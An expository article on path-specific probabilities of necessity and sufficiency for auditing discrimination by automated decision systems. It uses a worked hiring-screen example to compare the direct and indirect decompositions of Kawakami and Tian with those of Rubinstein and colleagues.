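# Path-specific probability of necessity and sufficiency in audits of algorithmic discrimination

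## The audit question and the causal concepts it needs

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of people who would have a particular outcome with a cause but not without it. In an audit of algorithmic discrimination, the cause is a protected attribute whose influence the auditor wants to examine, such as race or gender. The outcome is an adverse decision by an automated system, such as the rejection of a job application. Path-specific versions of the PNS, such as those in Kawakami and Tian's *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2025), divide this share by the path through which the cause affects the outcome.

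Suppose a company uses software to screen job applications. An auditor wants to know how many of the rejected applicants were rejected because of a protected attribute, such as gender, and by which route. The software might use gender directly in its calculation. Gender might also affect whether an applicant has a gap in their employment record, and the software might then lower the applicant's score because of the gap.

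The difference between the groups' rejection rates is the easiest figure to obtain, but it answers neither half of the question. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a 1975 analysis found that men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted. Gender could have influenced the admission decision directly, or it could have influenced which department a person applied to. Either could produce the same gap, and Plečko and Bareinboim show that purely statistical measures cannot distinguish such mechanisms even with unlimited data. Some auditors state this limitation in their procedures. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), a protocol for auditing decisions that vary by place, treats a significant disparity as evidence of a pattern that follows the protected group, but adds that it "is not proof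 of a causal mechanism of discrimination".

An average causal effect compares the rejection rate if everyone had the attribute with the rate if nobody had it, so it excludes group differences that the attribute did not cause. But it is a net figure. If the attribute causes some applicants to be rejected and prevents the rejection of others, these effects offset each other, and the average does not show how many applicants were affected in each way.

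### A hiring example

A small invented case makes these quantities concrete. Let $X = 1$ for members of the protected group and $X = 0$ for the comparison group, $M = 1$ for applicants with an employment gap, and $Y = 1$ for rejection. Gaps occur for 20% of the comparison group and 50% of the protected group. The screen rejects applicants at these rates:

| | No gap ($M=0$) | Gap ($M=1$) |
|---|---|---|
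| Comparison group ($X=0$) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Protected group ($X=1$) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Questions about what would have happened to an applicant need a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved noise. Here there are three:

$$X = f_X(U_X), \qquad M = f_M(X, U_M), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y).$$

The noise term $U_M$ stands for layoffs, illness and anything else that causes gaps, and $U_Y$ stands for everything else in an application that affects the screen's score. The noise terms are independent, so the example has no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor affects two of the three variables.

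We find an applicant's decision under another value of the attribute by replacing the equation for $X$ with a constant and solving the remaining equations with that applicant's noise terms unchanged. The solution is a potential outcome, written $Y_1$ for the decision with the attribute and $Y_0$ for the decision without it. For a member of the protected group, $Y_1$ is the decision the screen made, and $Y_0$ is unobserved.

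*Probabilities of causation* (1999), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets out three steps for reasoning about the hidden outcome. For a rejected applicant from the protected group who has a gap, one first uses these facts to narrow down the applicant's noise terms, then sets $X$ to 0, then works out whether the applicant would still have the gap and still be rejected. Several values of the noise usually fit the same facts, so the answer is a probability.

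Without confounding, the average potential outcomes equal the rejection rates in the two groups. Each is a weighted average over applicants with and without gaps:

$$P(Y_0 = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.28$$

$$P(Y_1 = 1) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$$

The average effect of the attribute is therefore $0.55 - 0.28 = 0.27$.

### Four response types

Every applicant has two potential decisions, which makes four possible combinations. Epidemiologists have long sorted patients in the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins, and *Sufficient component cause simulations* labels the types "doomed", "causal", "preventive" and "immune". The table uses plainer names for the types in the screen and shows two ways 100 applicants might divide among them.

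| Response type | With the attribute | Without it | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejected | rejected | rejected | 28 | 15 |
| Rejected only with the attribute | rejected | accepted | 27 | 40 |
| Rejected only without it | accepted | rejected | 0 | 13 |
| Never rejected | accepted | accepted | 45 | 32 |

Both populations reproduce the rates of the hiring example: 55 rejections with the attribute and 28 without. The average effect is 0.27 in both. The PNS is the share in the row "rejected only with the attribute", so it is 0.27 in A and 0.40 in B. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, state the general relation, which in the terms of this table reads

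$$\text{average effect} = P(\text{rejected only with}) - P(\text{rejected only without}).$$

The average effect equals the PNS only when the last row of that subtraction is empty, as in population A. Statisticians call this condition monotonicity. It means that no one who would be rejected without the attribute would be accepted with it.

Population B arises, up to rounding, when the decision an applicant would receive under one value of the attribute is independent of the decision they would receive under the other. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study systems whose outcomes stay random even when the values of all their causes are fixed. If such a system has no hidden variables, the PNS is the product of two observable rates, here $0.55 \times 0.72 = 0.396$. No applicant then has a fixed type, and the rows of the table give each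 person's chances.

How much an average effect can mislead depends on the mechanism that produces it. Pearl's example is a bet on a fair coin, where a player wins by guessing the side correctly. Betting heads and betting tails each win half the time, so the average effect of the choice is zero. But whenever the coin lands heads, the player wins by betting heads and would have lost by betting tails, so the PNS of betting heads is one half. If a bookmaker instead ignored the bet and paid out at random half the time, the frequencies would be the same but the PNS would be zero. No experiment on bets and winnings could distinguish the two games without knowledge of how the payout works.

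Further data sometimes help. Mueller and Pearl construct a hypothetical randomised trial in which a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both women and men. They then add records of patients who chose whether to take it. The combined data imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

Unlike a physician, a software auditor can observe both outcomes for the same person, because a program can process that person twice. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) does this with models that predict reoffending, changing the recorded race and leaving all other inputs alone. For a logistic regression, 41 predictions changed among 14,801 people in the protected group, 27 in one direction and 14 in the other. The paper proposes McNemar's test, which tests only for an imbalance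 between these two counts, and concludes that the models do not discriminate against the protected group and may favour it. This conclusion concerns the net effect, but whichever prediction is the adverse one, at least 14 people in the protected group received it only because of their recorded race. Because the other inputs are held fixed, the test also misses any influence of race through them.

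### Necessity, sufficiency and the PNS

Three probabilities describe how an attribute bears on a decision. Pearl defined them in the 1999 paper for causes and effects in general. In the notation of the hiring example they are:

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$$

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_1 = 1,\; Y_0 = 0)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a person with the attribute who received the adverse decision would have escaped it without the attribute. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that a person without the attribute who escaped the adverse decision would have received it with the attribute. The PNS covers everyone, regardless of their group or the screen's decision.

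The auditor's question about rejected applicants is therefore a question about PN. With no confounding, the response types occur in the same proportions in both groups. Of every 55 rejected members of the protected group, 27 would have passed the screen without the attribute if the applicants are like population A, and 40 if they are like population B. PN is 0.49 in population A and 0.73 in population B, even though the rejection rates are the same in both populations.

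The probability of necessity (PN) can be 0 even when the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1. In Pearl's example, two riflemen, both perfect shots, fire at a prisoner on the same order. The first man's shot was not necessary for the prisoner's death, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway, so PN is 0. But if there had been no order and the first man had fired regardless, the prisoner would still have died, so PS is 1. Similarly, if a screen marks an applicant down for gender by enough to reject them, but would also have rejected them for lacking a licence, gender was sufficient for the rejection but not necessary.

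Pearl proves that adding independent alternative causes of an outcome leaves PS unchanged. Suppose the company's screen also rejects a random tenth of all applicants. In population A, PS stays at 0.375, but PN falls from 0.49 to 0.41 and the PNS from 0.27 to 0.24, even though the screen handles the attribute as before. In an audit, a low PN can therefore mean either that the attribute matters little or that the screen rejects many people for other reasons.

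One identity ties the three together:

$$\text{PNS} = P(X=1, Y=1)\,\text{PN} + P(X=0, Y=0)\,\text{PS}.$$

An applicant for whom the attribute makes the difference either has it and was rejected by the screen, or lacks it and was accepted. The first term is the probability of the first case, and the second term is the probability of the second. If half of all applicants belong to the protected group, PNS in population A is $0.275 \times 0.491 + 0.36 \times 0.375 = 0.27$. The identity holds with or without confounding. Without confounding, the simpler relation $\text{PN} = \text{PNS}/P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ also holds.

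A year later Tian and Pearl (2000), in a paper also titled *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest limits that data place on these quantities. Their main example, an invented lawsuit over a drug, shows how much PN can differ from an average effect. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. But the patients who avoided the drug and died make up 1.4% of those outside the trial, 28 out of 2,000. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, which means that the drug killed both of those who died and PN is 1.

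### Direct and indirect effects

The employment gap is a mediator, a variable that the attribute affects and that affects the decision. This creates an indirect path from the attribute to rejection, in addition to the direct one. The direct path is easy to isolate by fixing the mediator for everyone and changing only the attribute. If no one has a gap, the attribute raises the rejection rate from 0.2 to 0.3, and if everyone has one, it raises the rate from 0.6 to 0.8. These differences, 0.10 and 0.20, are controlled direct effects. The indirect path can't be isolated in the same way, because there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct path.

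Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, solved the problem with nested potential outcomes. The outcome $Y_{0,M_1}$ is the decision an applicant would receive as a member of the comparison group but with the gap status they would have had as a member of the protected group. Its average combines the comparison group's rejection rates with the protected group's frequency of gaps:

$$P(Y_{0,M_1} = 1) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.40$$

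The natural indirect effect is the increase from $P(Y_0=1)$ to this figure, $0.40 - 0.28 = 0.12$. Pearl interprets it as the change in the comparison group if its members had the protected group's pattern of gaps but the screen still treated them as before.

The natural direct effect does the reverse, switching the attribute and leaving each applicant the gap status they would have had without it. The rate it needs is

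$$P(Y_{1,M_0} = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.40,$$

which matches the previous one only by an accident of the numbers, and the effect is again 0.12.

The two effects sum to 0.24, but the total effect is 0.27. The missing 0.03 is an interaction. A gap adds 0.5 to the rejection rate in the protected group and 0.4 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.1, and the attribute makes gaps more common by 0.3. The product of 0.1 and 0.3 is the interaction, which belongs to neither path alone. Some authors avoid this remainder by measuring one effect from a different starting point. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the indirect effect as $P(Y_1=1) - P(Y_{1,M_0}=1)$, which is 0.15 here, so the two effects sum to 0.27. Keeping the indirect effect at 0.12 and defining the direct effect as $0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15$ gives the same total. An auditor who reports how much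 of a disparity is direct has to state which convention they used.

No experiment can produce $Y_{0,M_1}$ for an actual person, because it combines a decision under one value of the attribute with a gap status under the other. Calculating its average from data requires assuming that, given the observed covariates, no hidden common cause links the attribute, mediator and outcome. Kawakami and Tian, following earlier work, call this assumption sequential ignorability. The hiring example satisfies it by construction.

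With more than one mediator, Pearl's method extends to any chosen set of paths. A change in the attribute passes only along those paths, and along all others the variables respond as if the attribute had not changed. The resulting difference in average outcome is a path-specific effect. Data do not always determine this effect, even without confounding.

Fairness researchers adopted these averages as measures of discrimination. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) finds direct discrimination where the effect along the direct path exceeds a threshold. It finds indirect discrimination where the effect through "redlining attributes", such as a postcode that stands in for race, exceeds the same threshold. Which paths should count is partly a moral and legal matter. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) leaves the choice to the domain in question,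 while *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) makes it depend on whether the mediator can justify the difference it transmits.

The effect along one path is still an average, so people rejected because of the attribute and people spared because of it cancel out, as they do in the total effect. Among applicants without a gap, the direct effect of 0.10 fits a screen that rejects 10 in every 100 because of the attribute and spares no one, but it also fits one that rejects 30 and spares 20 others. If the numbers rejected and spared were equal, the effect would be zero, and an audit that applied a threshold to it would find no direct discrimination. Kawakami and Tian's direct and indirect PNS count only the people for whom the attribute causes the adverse outcome, without subtracting those it spares.

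## How necessity and sufficiency are divided among causal paths

To divide the PNS, an auditor has to decide which path led to each rejection that the attribute causes. Kawakami and Tian settle this with one extra potential outcome per applicant. Their method is easiest to follow when the screen's mechanism is fully known, so the hiring example needs more detail.

Suppose the screen ranks applicants from 0 to 100 on everything except the attribute and employment gaps. Higher ranks are better, and every rank is equally common. The screen rejects anyone whose rank falls below a cut-off, which depends on the applicant's group and on whether they have a gap:

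| Cut-off rank | No gap ($M=0$) | Gap ($M=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group ($X=0$) | 20 | 60 |
| Protected group ($X=1$) | 30 | 80 |

Of every 100 applicants, 50 would have no gap whichever group they belonged to, 20 would have a gap in either case, and 30 would have one only as members of the protected group. These proportions are the same at every rank. The model reproduces all the rates in the hiring example. The attribute can only raise an applicant's cut-off, so it never prevents a rejection. These applicants are therefore population A, with a total PNS of 0.27.

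### Fixing the mediator for everyone

The simplest path-specific measure is the controlled direct PNS, in which everyone has the same value $m$ of the mediator:

$$\text{controlled direct PNS}(m) = P(Y_{0,m} = 0,\; Y_{1,m} = 1)$$

For $m = 1$, the first condition is that the applicant would pass the screen as a member of the comparison group with a gap, and the second is that the same applicant would fail it as a member of the protected group with a gap. Applicants with ranks from 60 to 80 meet both conditions, so the controlled direct PNS is 0.20. For $m = 0$, applicants with ranks from 20 to 30 meet both conditions, so the controlled direct PNS is 0.10.

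This measure suits questions about policy changes. If the company stopped collecting employment dates and the screen treated everyone as having no gap, the attribute would still cause 10 in every 100 applicants to be rejected.

But the controlled direct PNS isn't a part of the total. Half of the 20 applicants in the case $m = 1$ would never have a gap. Their ranks are between 60 and 80, so without a gap they would pass the screen in either group. They count only because the calculation gives them a gap. As with average effects, the controlled direct measure has no matching indirect measure.

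### Direct and indirect PNS

Kawakami and Tian's other two measures leave each applicant the gap status they would really have had in one group or the other. They call these measures the natural direct and natural indirect PNS. With binary variables, the definitions are:

$$\text{direct PNS} = P(Y_0 = 0,\; Y_1 = 1,\; Y_{0,M_1} = 0)$$

$$\text{indirect PNS} = P(Y_0 = 0,\; Y_1 = 1,\; Y_{0,M_1} = 1)$$

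The first two conditions, acceptance without the attribute and rejection with it, define the total PNS. The third concerns the nested potential outcome $Y_{0,M_1}$, which is the screen's decision under the comparison group's cut-offs and the gap status the applicant would have in the protected group. An applicant who meets the first two conditions counts toward the direct PNS if the screen would accept them in this case, and toward the indirect PNS if it would reject them.

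Suppose two applicants, with ranks 50 and 70, would have a gap only as members of the protected group. Both would clear the cut-off of 20 in the comparison group, where they have no gap, and fall below the cut-off of 80 in the protected group, where they have one. In the hybrid case, the cut-off is 60. The applicant with rank 50 falls below it, so the gap is enough to cause the rejection and that applicant's case is indirect. The applicant with rank 70 clears it, so that applicant's case is direct.

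If an applicant would have the same gap status in both groups, the hybrid case is identical to their case as a member of the comparison group. The attribute can then affect them only directly, and the definitions agree.

The cut-offs determine the whole division. Of every 100 applicants, 30 would have a gap only with the attribute. Among these 30, the 12 with ranks from 20 to 60 are indirect cases, and the 6 with ranks from 60 to 80 are direct cases. The attribute also directly causes the rejection of 5 of the 50 applicants who never have a gap and 4 of the 20 who always do. The direct PNS is therefore (6 + 5 + 4)/100 = 0.15, and the indirect PNS is 12/100 = 0.12.

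Kawakami and Tian introduce each measure with a question. For the indirect PNS, they ask whether the attribute would still be necessary and sufficient if it acted only through the mediator. The definition matches this question well because $Y_0$ and $Y_{0,M_1}$ differ only in the gap status.

The direct PNS concerns whether the attribute would still be necessary and sufficient if it had no influence through the mediator, but its definition matches this question less closely. The definition compares $Y_{0,M_1}$ with $Y_1$, which holds the gap status fixed at the value the attribute produced. If the attribute had not given the applicant with rank 70 a gap, their cut-off in the protected group would have been 30 and they would have passed. The attribute would therefore not have been sufficient without its influence through the gap, yet the definition includes this applicant in the direct PNS.

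The general definitions also cover outcomes on a scale, such as a risk score. The total PNS is $P(Y_{x'} < y \le Y_x)$, the probability that the score would be below a threshold $y$ without the attribute but at or above it with the attribute. The third condition is whether the hybrid score $Y_{x',M_x}$ reaches the threshold. Auditors can also restrict every measure to people with particular covariate values, such as applicants with a given level of education.

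### Why the two parts add up to the total

Everyone in the total PNS meets the first two conditions. In the hybrid case the screen would either accept or reject each of them, and no one can fall into both groups. By the law of total probability,

$$P(Y_0=0, Y_1=1) = P(Y_0=0, Y_1=1, Y_{0,M_1}=0) + P(Y_0=0, Y_1=1, Y_{0,M_1}=1).$$

The left side is the total PNS, and the terms on the right are the direct and indirect PNS, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't require monotonicity or the absence of confounding, which matter only when an auditor calculates the terms from data.

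In the previous section, the average direct and indirect effects left a remainder of 0.03 when both started from the comparison group. The PNS has no remainder because the definitions assign every affected person to exactly one part. Each path's share of the total therefore always lies between 0 and 1. In population A, the direct share is 15 out of 27, or 56%.

Kawakami and Tian point out that shares of an average effect can be meaningless. Suppose an attribute raises the rejection rate by 10 percentage points directly and lowers it by 8 points through a mediator. The total effect is 2 points, so the direct share is 500% and the indirect share is −400%. The PNS avoids such results by excluding everyone the attribute keeps from being rejected, including anyone it would cause to be rejected along one path but keeps from being rejected along another.

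The two parts add up to the total, but this is weak evidence that they measure paths. They would still add up if the third condition were replaced by any other that each applicant either meets or fails, such as being left-handed. The case for this division therefore has to rest on the meaning of $Y_{0,M_1}$.

Like the total, the division depends on the mechanism. In population B, each potential gap status and each potential decision is an independent random draw. The rejection rates and gap frequencies don't change, but the direct PNS becomes 0.24 and the indirect PNS 0.16.

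### Direct and indirect PN and PS

The PNS describes the whole population of applicants, but an applicant who complains about a rejection wants to know about their own case. Kawakami and Tian therefore define versions that condition on evidence, meaning the person's actual attribute and either their actual outcome or a range that contains it. If a screen produces scores, an auditor could use such a range to examine only the members of the protected group who narrowly missed the cut-off.

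PN and PS are both special cases of the PNS with evidence. Adding the third condition divides each of them in two:

| Measure | Definition | Population A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct PN | $P(Y_0=0,\, Y_{0,M_1}=0 \mid X=1, Y=1)$ | 0.27 |
| Indirect PN | $P(Y_0=0,\, Y_{0,M_1}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1)$ | 0.22 |
| Direct PS | $P(Y_1=1,\, Y_{0,M_1}=0 \mid X=0, Y=0)$ | 0.21 |
| Indirect PS | $P(Y_1=1,\, Y_{0,M_1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$ | 0.17 |

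The same proof as before shows that the direct and indirect PN add up to PN, and likewise for PS. Of every 55 rejected members of the protected group, 15 are direct cases and 12 are indirect. The screen would have rejected the other 28 even without the attribute.

Direct PN is closely related to the test in which an auditor changes only the recorded attribute and reruns the program. A rejected member of the protected group already has the gap status $M_1$ in their file, so the result of the rerun is $Y_{0,M_1}$. In population A, the rerun would change 15 of every 55 rejections into acceptances, and this proportion equals the direct PN.

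The agreement isn't guaranteed. For instance, the attribute might prevent gaps for some people. Such a person could pass when the auditor changes only the attribute, but if they had really belonged to the comparison group, they would have had a gap and the screen would still have rejected them. The re-run would change their result even though the attribute was not necessary for their rejection.

When the same test is applied to accepted members of the comparison group, changing the attribute produces $Y_{1,M_0}$, because their files contain the gap status $M_0$. Kawakami and Tian's direct and indirect PS instead depend on $Y_{0,M_1}$, which requires knowing whether these applicants would have had a gap if they had belonged to the protected group.

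When an auditor knows that a rejected applicant had a gap, the controlled direct PNS with evidence can take that into account. Rejected members of the protected group with gaps all rank below 80, and those ranked 60 or above would have passed if they had belonged to the comparison group and still had a gap, so the probability is 0.25. Kawakami and Tian leave the mediator out of the evidence for their main direct and indirect measures because calculating them from data would then require a stricter assumption.

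### Applicants whom both paths affect

The definitions use one hybrid case, but there are two. The other is $Y_{1,M_0}$, which combines the protected group's cut-offs with the applicant's gap status in the comparison group. The first hybrid shows whether the indirect path alone would bring about the rejection, and the second shows whether the direct path alone would. Together they sort the 27 affected applicants in every 100 into four types:

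| What brings about the rejection | $Y_{0,M_1}$ | $Y_{1,M_0}$ | Applicants | Division by $Y_{0,M_1}$ | Division by $Y_{1,M_0}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direct path | 0 | 1 | 9 | direct | direct |
| Only the indirect path | 1 | 0 | 9 | indirect | indirect |
| Either path alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | indirect | direct |
| Both paths together | 0 | 0 | 6 | direct | indirect |

The last two types consist entirely of applicants who would have a gap only as members of the protected group. Three of them have ranks between 20 and 30, so either disadvantage alone would put them below the cut-off, which is 30 for members of the protected group without a gap and 60 for members of the comparison group with one. Kawakami and Tian's definition nevertheless assigns them to the indirect path. Another six have ranks between 60 and 80, high enough to clear the cut-off with either disadvantage alone but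 not with both. The definition assigns them to the direct path.

Using $Y_{1,M_0}$ in the definition instead would reverse both assignments. The two parts would still add up to 0.27, by the same proof, but the direct PNS would fall from 0.15 to 0.12 and the indirect PNS would rise from 0.12 to 0.15. An auditor asking which path accounts for more of the discrimination would therefore get opposite answers from the two definitions, for the same screen and applicants. The causal model gives no reason to prefer either hybrid, so the division of these nine applicants is a convention.

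The choice of convention determines which path is assessed for necessity and which for sufficiency. With $Y_{0,M_1}$, the direct PNS consists of the affected people for whom the direct path was necessary, meaning that they would pass if it were removed and the effect through the gap remained. The indirect PNS consists of those for whom the indirect path was sufficient. With $Y_{1,M_0}$, the direct PNS consists of those for whom the direct path was sufficient, and the indirect PNS consists of those for whom the indirect path was necessary.

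An auditor can therefore choose between the conventions based on which path is under suspicion. If the suspicion is that the program uses gender itself, and the company can justify considering gaps, the natural question is how many of the affected applicants would not have been rejected if the program had stopped using gender. Kawakami and Tian's direct PNS counts these applicants. If the suspicion concerns gaps, the natural question is how many would not have been rejected if gender had no longer influenced gaps, which the indirect part under the other convention counts. An auditor who wants both answers can add them, but the sum counts twice the six applicants who need both paths and leaves out the three for whom either is enough. The table's four rows give more information than either division.

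### Two or more mediators

Few decisions have only one mediator. *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) extends the method to a second mediator $N$ that the first can affect. In the hiring example, $N = 1$ might stand for a low rating in an automated interview, which could depend on the attribute and on whether the applicant has a gap. The attribute can then lead to rejection along four paths: directly, through the gap alone, through the rating alone, and through the gap and then the rating.

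The extended method assigns each affected applicant to a path in two steps. The first step, which is the old third condition, gives a member of the comparison group the gap status they would have had in the protected group and lets the interview rating change accordingly. If the screen would then reject them, the case belongs to one of the two paths that begin with the gap. Otherwise it belongs to the direct path or to the path through the rating alone.

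The second step depends on the result of the first. If the gap and its consequences were enough for a rejection, the method restores the interview rating to what it would have been without the attribute, $N_{0,M_0}$. An applicant who would still be rejected is assigned to the path through the gap alone, and one who would now pass is assigned to the path through the gap and the rating. If the gap and its consequences were not enough, the method instead changes the rating to the one the applicant would have received in the protected group, $N_{1,M_1}$. If this leads to rejection, the applicant is assigned to the path through the rating alone, and otherwise to the direct path, the only one left.

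| Path | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to M \to Y$ | $Y_{0,M_1} = 1$ | $Y_{0,M_1,N_{0,M_0}} = 1$ |
| $X \to M \to N \to Y$ | $Y_{0,M_1} = 1$ | $Y_{0,M_1,N_{0,M_0}} = 0$ |
| $X \to N \to Y$ | $Y_{0,M_1} = 0$ | $Y_{0,M_1,N_{1,M_1}} = 1$ |
| $X \to Y$ | $Y_{0,M_1} = 0$ | $Y_{0,M_1,N_{1,M_1}} = 0$ |

Each path-specific PNS is the probability that the two conditions in its row hold and that $Y_0 = 0$ and $Y_1 = 1$. The four probabilities add up to the total PNS because the first step splits the affected applicants into two groups and the second splits each group in two. If an auditor ignored the interview rating, the direct PNS would be the sum of the last two rows and the indirect PNS would be the sum of the first two.

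Suppose a screen rejects applicants based on penalty points, and the attribute adds one point along each of the four paths. Applicants differ in how many of these points it takes to reject them. Under the convention, an applicant is assigned to the path through the gap alone if one point is enough for rejection, although any of the four paths would have supplied that point. An applicant is assigned to the path through the gap and the rating if it takes two points, to the path through the rating alone if it takes three, and to the direct path if it takes all four.

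In effect, the method switches on the paths in a fixed order and assigns each person to the path that changes the decision. Four paths can be switched on in 24 orders. As long as every path pushes towards rejection, the paths' shares add up to the total in every order, but the same person can be assigned to different paths in different orders.

It might seem fairer to switch on each path separately and leave the other three off. Pearl's path-specific effects for averages follow this approach. For the path through the gap alone, it would give the measure

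$$P(Y_0 = 0,\; Y_{0,M_1,N_{0,M_0}} = 1).$$

Kawakami and Tian reject such definitions because the measures don't add up to the total PNS. In the penalty-point example, an applicant who would be rejected for a single point is counted in all four measures, while one who would be rejected only with two or more points is counted in none, so the sum can be larger or smaller than the total. These measures also lack the condition $Y_1 = 1$, so they include people whom one path would harm but who would still be accepted under the attribute's full effect.

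Three mediators in a known causal order have eight paths and eight measures, and each measure has five conditions. Each additional mediator doubles the number of paths, so ten mediators have 1,024. In 2025, Kawakami and Tian left it to future research to find a definition that applies to any path in any causal graph and has parts that add up to the total. Their definitions don't cover a program that uses dozens of features without a clear causal order.

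### Mediated probabilities of causation

Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024) published a different division in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, a year before Kawakami and Tian's. They start from cases where both a bad outcome and a bad value of the mediator have already occurred. Their main example is the lawsuit that accused Harvard University of discriminating against Asian American applicants. One theory in the case was that admissions officers gave these applicants worse personality assessments because of their perceived race, and rejected them because of the assessments. In this example, the attribute is perceived race, the mediator is a poor assessment, and the outcome is a rejection.

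The plaintiffs object to the assessment itself, so they consider a rejection through the indirect path impermissible. An employment gap is different because a company might defend it as relevant to the job. Rubinstein and colleagues use the case only to illustrate their definitions. They simplify its causal structure, set legal considerations aside and assume that the decision an applicant would receive under another racial identity is well defined, which they acknowledge is controversial.

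Their total mediated probability of causation is

$$\delta = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1,\, M_1 = 1).$$

In the Harvard example, it applies to people who would receive a poor assessment and a rejection as Asian American applicants. It is the probability that such a person would have been admitted as a white applicant. Two further probabilities add up to it:

$$\text{indirect: } \psi = P(Y_{1,M_0} = 0,\; Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1,\, M_1 = 1)$$

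$$\text{direct: } \zeta = P(Y_{1,M_0} = 1,\; Y_0 = 0 \mid Y_1 = 1,\, M_1 = 1)$$

The hybrid case here is $Y_{1,M_0}$. The applicant is still Asian American but has the assessment they would have received as a white applicant. If that would have led to admission, the rejection counts as indirect. Rubinstein and colleagues thus use the convention that assigns people who need both paths to the indirect path, and people for whom either is enough to the direct path. (Kawakami and Tian compare the two sets of definitions in their paper, but their comparison swaps the labels of $\psi$ and $\zeta$.)

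Unlike the PNS and PN, the main measures that Rubinstein and colleagues define are limited to people with a given value of the mediator. They argue that it is natural to take the mediator into account once it is known. They also define versions that ignore it and add up to the ordinary probability of causation, but see little practical use for them. If the attribute can only worsen the mediator and a rejected person's mediator is good, the attribute can have caused the rejection only directly, so the whole probability of causation belongs to the direct path.

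In the hiring example, these choices change the picture considerably:

| Measure | People described | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNS, Kawakami and Tian | all applicants | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| PN, Kawakami and Tian | rejected, protected group | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | rejected, protected group, with a gap | 0.175 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

The direct path has the larger figure in the first two rows, but in the last row the indirect figure is more than twice the direct one. Part of the change comes from leaving out applicants without gaps, who are all direct cases. With Kawakami and Tian's hybrid, the figures for rejected applicants with gaps would be 0.25 direct and 0.30 indirect. The rest of the change comes from using the other hybrid. Two audits of this screen could therefore report very different divisions even if neither made a mistake.

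The indirect probability has a convenient upper limit. A rejection can come through the gap only if the attribute caused the gap in the first place. Rubinstein and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the indirect probability is the product of two factors: the probability that the attribute caused the gap, and the probability that the gap then caused the rejection. The second factor can't exceed 1, so

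$$\psi \le P(M_0 = 0 \mid M_1 = 1).$$

The right side is the probability of causation with respect to the mediator. In the hiring example, 50 of every 100 applicants would have a gap if they were members of the protected group, and 30 of those 50 would not have one otherwise, so the limit is 0.6. The second factor is 0.625, and the indirect probability is $0.6 \times 0.625 = 0.375$.

An auditor can calculate the limit from data on the attribute and the mediator, without data on the decisions. This could be useful where a legal standard sets a threshold. For example, claimants in the United States' vaccine injury programme have to show that a vaccine "more likely than not" caused their injury. Suppose a similar standard applied to indirect discrimination, and gaps occurred for 40% of the comparison group instead of 20%. The limit would be $1 - 0.4/0.5 = 0.2$, so indirect causation could not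 be more likely than not, however the screen treated gaps.

As Rubinstein and colleagues say, calculating the limit requires far weaker assumptions than calculating the indirect probability itself. But the step from the limit to the indirect probability still relies on their product formula, which assumes that the factors behind an applicant's gap are independent of those behind the decision. Suppose half of the protected group's gaps are due to the attribute, and the screen rejects exactly the applicants with those gaps, because of the gaps. The limit is 0.5, even though every rejection came through the indirect path.

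## When data determine the measures exactly

An auditor who knows a screen's full mechanism can count direct and indirect cases applicant by applicant, but most auditors have only records of each applicant's group, gap status, background and decision. Kawakami and Tian prove that such records can determine the direct and indirect PNS exactly if there are no hidden common causes (sequential ignorability) and the attribute moves no one in the unexpected direction (monotonicity).

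### Why a perfect experiment is not enough

Suppose an auditor could assign group membership at random to an unlimited number of applicants. The experiment would give the two rejection rates, 0.55 with the attribute and 0.28 without it. But the PNS is the proportion of applicants who would be accepted without the attribute and rejected with it. As Tian and Pearl point out, no one can observe both outcomes for the same applicant, because each applicant takes part in only one arm of the experiment.

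The shares of the four response types add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, but the experiment supplies only two equations. Populations A and B are two of the many solutions. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, work out how many more constraints such problems need. Two groups and two possible decisions require one more. The direct and indirect PNS involve three potential outcomes, $Y_0$, $Y_{0,M_1}$ and $Y_1$, which have eight possible combinations, so even an auditor who knew all three rates would need four more constraints.

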